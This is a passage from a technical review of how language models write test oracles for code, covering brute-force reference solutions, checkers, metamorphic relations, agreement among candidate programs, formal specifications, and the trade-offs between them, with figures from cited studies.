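Running code helped the smallest model most and may have hurt Mistral Large, though with 76 problems a difference of a few points could be due to chance. On the full set of 442 problems, GPT-4 Turbo gained only 1.3 points. When its program had a bug that showed on at least one test input, running the program gave the right output 39% of the time, compared with 54% for working through the pseudocode.

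These models are from 2024. The best current ones write correct programs for about 90% of LiveCodeBench problems, so running the code should now work much better.

### Slow reference solutions

Even if a model can write a correct program to check against, one reason not to use it in place of the program under test is that it can be slow. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *ALGO*, prompted ChatGPT for brute-force solutions, which try every possibility, and separately for efficient ones. They ignored speed when marking both.

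| Collection | Brute-force programs correct | Efficient programs correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LeetCode (35 recent problems) | 88.5% | 41.2% |
| CodeContests | 72.0% | 7.9% |
| HumanEval | 70.1% | 72.5% |

In one of the LeetCode problems, a mechanic of rank *r* needs *r* × *n*² minutes to repair *n* cars, and the program must find the shortest time in which a team can repair them all. With ten cars and four mechanics of ranks 4, 2, 3 and 1, there are only 286 ways to share out the work. A brute-force program tries them all and finds that the shortest time is 16 minutes. An output judge could confirm that 16 minutes is enough (the mechanics repair 2, 2, 2 and 4 cars), but it would also have to rule out every shorter time. So the brute-force program helps with optimisation tasks, where judging has little or no advantage.

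It works only on small inputs, though, because larger ones can have too many possibilities to check. Ten mechanics, for example, can share 100 cars in more than four trillion ways. ALGO limits each input variable to a length of 10, so it can miss bugs that appear only on larger inputs, and it can't detect whether a program is too slow. These limits may partly explain why its verdicts on LeetCode programs matched the site's only 74% of the time.

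The paper also compares expected outputs computed by code with ones the model states directly. ChatGPT wrote 20 programs for each CodeContests problem, and tests determined which one to submit. The submitted programs solved 4.4% of the problems when the tests were the examples from the problem statement, 6.8% when ChatGPT wrote the tests directly, and 12.0% with ALGO's tests. ALGO can also generate as many tests as necessary, so more accurate outputs may not explain the whole difference.

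Brute force did not help on HumanEval, because the descriptions already give the steps. Much business software is like this. There is no slower and more obvious way to write `shipping_cost`, so a reference solution would be a second attempt at the same function, and a model that misread the docstring once might misread it again.

Tambon and Papadakis distinguish TRAILS from methods that need a trusted oracle, such as a reference solution, because they consider it typical for no such oracle to exist. A model can still write a reference solution, but there is no reason to trust it yet. *When Specifications Conflict* (2026) describes some precautions. DeepSeek-V4-Pro writes reference programs for two conflicting versions of a specification, and the expected outputs come only from running those programs. Each program must reproduce examples chosen to distinguish the two versions, pass the tests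 for its own version and fail the tests for the other.

Running a reference solution also doesn't show that the input is valid, as Liang and colleagues point out.

### Checkers that accept any valid output

A reference solution returns one answer, so comparing with it still raises false alarms when several answers are valid. A checker avoids this by examining the program's output directly. For the task of finding two numbers with a given sum, it could be

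```python
def valid_pair(numbers, target, a, b):
    rest = list(numbers)
    for n in (a, b):
        if n not in rest:
            return False
        rest.remove(n)
    return a + b == target
```

This checker accepts every valid pair in either order and rejects a pair that uses a number more often than the list contains it. Like an output judge, a checker decides whether an output is correct, but the model reasons only once, before it sees any output. If a tester runs the checker on many generated inputs, it becomes a property test.

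*Solvita* (2026), a system for competitive programming, has a model write checkers that work without a reference answer. For problems with a unique answer, the prompt calls for a checker that computes the answer by brute force and compares it with the output, even though the prompt includes the claim that "Verifying a solution is far easier than computing it." The checker tests the output against the constraints only for problems with several valid answers. One suggested constraint is that the value is optimal, which can be as hard to check as the problem is to solve.

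*CodeContests+* (2025) reports that its checker-writing agent made most of its mistakes on problems with several valid answers, and that it rejected right answers more often than it accepted wrong ones. These problems matter most here because the agent has to write their checkers itself. For the other problems, it picks a ready-made checker, such as one that compares decimal numbers.

One can test a checker before using it. In *AutoCode* (2025), a model writes 40 test cases, each with a valid input, a plausible output that may be wrong, the reference solution's output and the verdict the checker should give. The model then writes three checkers, and the system keeps the one that agrees with the most verdicts. This should catch careless mistakes, but it is less likely to catch a misunderstanding of the problem, because the same model supplies the verdicts.

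### Relations between several runs

Sometimes nobody knows the correct output, but it is clear how two outputs should be related. A tester may not know the sine of 1.234 to 100 digits, but sin(π − *x*) must equal sin *x*, so the program should return the same value for 1.234 and π − 1.234. Adding a price limit to a hotel search should return a subset of the original results. Testers call these rules metamorphic relations. In 2018, Google bought GraphicsFuzz, a company that used them to find faults in graphics drivers.

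A metamorphic relation can miss a bug that affects both runs in the same way. `isLeapYear` should give the same answer for any year and the year 400 years later, but the faulty version that checks only divisibility by 4 passes this test. A better relation is that any 400 consecutive years contain exactly 97 leap years. The faulty version gives 100, which proves it is wrong but doesn't show which years it gets wrong.

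There is some evidence that models can write such checks from good documentation. Jiang, Zhu and Khurshid (2024), in *Generating executable oracles to check conformance of client code*, gave language models the documentation of widely used classes from the JDK, Java's standard development kit, but no code. The models wrote oracles for 90.3% of the documented properties and 98.9% of the documented exceptions (errors that a method should raise). Of all the oracles, 98.8% compiled and 96.4% accurately reflected the documentation.

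One of these properties is that `x.equals(y)` must give the same answer as `y.equals(x)`. The paper illustrates it with a class for points in a plane and a subclass for points in space. Calling `equals` on (3, 4) with (3, 4, 5) as the argument returns true, because the method compares only the first two coordinates, but the reverse call returns false. An oracle that calls `equals` in both directions and compares the results finds the bug without an expected output for either call.

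The 96.4% is probably close to the best case. Java's documentation is unusually precise, and the models' training data surely included many explanations of the rules for `equals`. The Java oracles that models wrote from vague business requirements agreed with the program only 64% to 86% of the time. The JDK figures measure agreement with the documentation, not how many bugs the oracles catch.

(Even the paper's example has a small flaw. The documentation limits the rule to objects that aren't null, Java's marker for "no object". The example oracle reports a violation if exactly one of its two arguments is null, which would be a false alarm.)

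### Agreement among several programs

Another option is to have a model write several programs and see where they agree. *CodeT* (2022) also has a model write tests, runs every program on every test, and chooses a program that agrees both with the tests and with other programs. Neither the programs nor the tests need to be reliable by themselves, because wrong ones should agree less often than right ones. On HumanEval, *CodeT* solved 65.8% of the problems, 18.8 percentage points more than the underlying model. Taherkhani and colleagues use the same kind of agreement to discard invalid tests.

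Agreement among candidate programs can help even without tests. In *Inference-Time Code Selection via Symbolic Equivalence Partitioning*, Cho, Wang and colleagues (2026) group programs that behave alike, without further calls to a model. With ten candidates per problem, this raised average selection accuracy on LiveCodeBench from 56.5% to 64.7%.

Disagreement is stronger evidence than agreement. If an input has one right output and two programs return different ones, at least one program is wrong. Suppose a model's programs are wrong on an input with probability *e*. Two of them can then disagree at most 2*e* of the time, so

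$$e\ge\frac{\text{rate of disagreement}}{2}$$

If two programs written by a model disagree on 30% of inputs, the model's error rate is at least 15%. *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2025) develops a bound of this kind. In tests of 16 models on two benchmarks, checking for disagreement detected two thirds of incorrect programs without false positives. This method can't detect an error that all the programs share, and the bound fails when several outputs are valid, since two correct programs may then disagree.

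Programs by different models tend to fail in similar ways, so shared errors are common enough to matter. Han and colleagues ran into a related problem when they used predicted outputs to choose among 20 programs by Llama 3.1 8B. On easy LiveCodeBench problems, the chosen program was right 54.2% of the time with outputs the model had stated directly, but only 48.6% with outputs from TestChain. They suspect this is because TestChain gets its outputs from the same kind of programs it is supposed to rank. TestChain was better at predicting outputs but worse at finding bugs, which is a good reason not to evaluate oracles by the accuracy of their expected outputs alone.

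Agreement also depends on the inputs. If no input reaches the boundary case, a wrong majority looks the same as a right one. *Semantic Voting* (2026) compares three ways of counting the programs' votes and, when the inputs are good, finds no significant difference between them in any of 18 configurations. The choice of inputs changed the results by up to 11.3 percentage points.

### Asking the model only where programs disagree

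LLMCodeChoice has a model choose among outputs that the candidate programs have already produced, so the earlier description of it as predicting the right output was inaccurate. It is closer to a judge, so comparing it with S\* would not settle whether judging beats writing oracles.

In *Oracle-guided Program Selection from Large Language Models*, Fan, Ruan and colleagues (2024) first look for inputs on which the candidate programs return different outputs, such as, perhaps, 1900 for `isLeapYear`. The model then selects the output most likely to be right according to the problem description. This method solved 3.6% to 7% more problems than CodeT on two collections of short Python problems. The selected outputs also helped reveal ambiguous task descriptions and wrong reference solutions in the benchmarks.

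They base the design on an observation, which they say their experiments confirmed, that models are better oracles when selecting an output from several choices. This bears on whether judging is easier, but we would expect part of the advantage from any multiple-choice test. The extra right answers are useful when the aim is to pick a program, but someone with a single program has no options to choose from.

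Yuviler and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *ExPairT-LLM*, criticise LLMCodeChoice for assuming that the model is always right and for struggling to find inputs when the problem restricts them in complex ways. In their system, the model compares two lists of outputs at a time, and the system keeps the group of programs that wins the most comparisons. The model then looks for an input on which the remaining programs give different outputs, and the system runs them to confirm this.

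For example, suppose four programs are meant to return the length of a word. For "Banana", two of them return 6, and the others return 5 and 4. The model selects 6, but one of the two programs that returned 6 does so for every input. A second input, "Apple", reveals the error because the correct output is 5. Yuviler and Drachsler-Cohen report a success rate 16.6% higher than CodeT's on average over four collections. They assume that at least one candidate program is correct.

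### Testing the expected outputs on a model-written program

Nexus starts with stated outputs and uses code to correct them. Four model agents discuss each expected output. One compares it with the specification, one looks for edge cases, one checks general properties (a sorted list must contain the same items as before), and one works through a likely algorithm. A fifth agent settles their disagreements. A model then writes a program from the specification, and the system runs it on the inputs. If a result differs from the expected output, a model uses the error message to revise the expected output. The cycle repeats until the two match or the system reaches a limit.

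Huang and colleagues report that, with GPT-4.1-mini on LiveCodeBench, 57.7% of the expected outputs were right using Nexus, which runs code, compared with 46.3% using CANDOR, an earlier system in which agents only discuss. Discussion alone can lower accuracy: on HumanEval, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model got 45.6% right when it stated outputs directly, 18.8% with CANDOR and 76.6% with Nexus. The two systems' discussions also differ, so running code doesn't explain the whole gap between them.

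The program that Nexus writes may be wrong. If it is, a correct expected output fails the check, and the revision may replace it with the program's wrong output. This is like copying a bug from the code under test, but Nexus's program may have a different bug. The wrong expected output would then raise a false alarm instead of hiding the bug in the code under test.

### Proving that an output is correct

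The strictest kind of checking code is a formal specification. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, had models write specifications for the 164 HumanEval problems in the language of Rocq, a program that checks proofs. One problem is to sort every third item of a list and leave the rest unchanged. Its specification requires that the output contain the same items as the input, that the items in every third position be in order, and that the other positions be unchanged. To accept an input-output pair, a model has to prove that it meets all three conditions, and Rocq checks the proof.

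A specification counted as good if a model could prove that the specification accepts all the right outputs and couldn't prove that it accepts any of ten wrong ones. Scores ranged from 1.2% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 28.0% for Gemini 3 Pro Preview. Much of the difficulty seems to be in the proofs, because even with specifications written by experts, the best model could prove that all the right outputs were accepted for only 30.5% of the problems.

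That standard is harsh, since each problem had about 756 correct outputs. The same model found a proof for the first correct output on 75.6% of the problems, which is a fairer guide to how the method would do on a single output. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones are probably better at proofs.

A failed proof doesn't show that an output is wrong, because the model may have missed a valid proof. So this method is better at confirming right outputs than at catching bugs. It also depends on the specification being correct. For a single output, an ordinary checker is often enough, since a few loops can test all three parts of the sorting specification.

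### Cost, repeatability and inspection

Whether writing an oracle takes fewer tokens than judging outputs depends on how often a tester reuses the oracle. Suppose, for illustration, that writing a checker takes 20,000 tokens and judging one output takes 2,000. Judging nine outputs, the most that TRAILS judges, would take 18,000 tokens, slightly fewer than writing the checker. Judging 756 outputs would take about 1.5 million, and a project that reruns its tests after every change would have to judge an output again each time that output changed.

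If the output hasn't changed, a tester can reuse the judge's earlier verdict. Storing an accepted output as the expected output turns that verdict into an ordinary assertion. This works well for programs with one right output per input, but if the judge missed a bug, the assertion will fail when someone fixes the bug.

Checking code also normally gives the same verdict every time. If a judge wrongly rejects 1% of correct outputs, it would raise about five false alarms on 500 correct outputs, and possibly a different five on the next run. A wrong assertion raises the same false alarm on every run, but a developer has to fix it only once.

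A readable assertion helps only if developers notice when it is wrong. Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, showed 86 Python programmers short functions with model-written assertions and asked whether each assertion correctly described the function. The programmers recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the wrong ones, and they were about equally confident in both cases. Half the assertions were wrong, so these rates correspond to an MCC of about 0.24.

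One function in the study returns the items that two lists have in common, sorted and without duplicates. This assertion about its result, `ret`, looks reasonable:

```python
assert ret == sorted([value for value in l1
                      if value in l2 and ret.count(value) == 1])
```

But if `l1` is 1, 1, 2 and `l2` is 1, 4, the function correctly returns a single 1, while the right-hand side contains two 1s, so the assertion fails on a correct output.

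Adding an explanation in ordinary language didn't help overall. Poor explanations led to worse judgements than good ones, and they made the programmers more confident than no explanation did. These results also cast doubt on whether developers can use a judge's written reasoning to check its verdicts.

The experiment probably understates what developers can do. The researchers used only functions for which GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 had written both a correct and a plausible wrong assertion, and they had developers read the assertions without running them. Running the assertion above on a list with duplicates reveals the problem at once. *ALGO* argues that checking a brute-force program is much easier than checking an efficient one, which seems likely, but Kaufman and colleagues' results are a reason to test that claim.

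An output judge is most useful for requirements that are hard to express in code. Suppose a program must tell customers in plain language why their payment failed and what they can do about it. Checking code can confirm that the message contains the amount and date, but not that a customer would understand it. Comparing the message with a single expected output wouldn't work either, because many different messages would be acceptable. A tester can use code to check the amount and date on every run, and a judge to assess the message whenever its wording changes.
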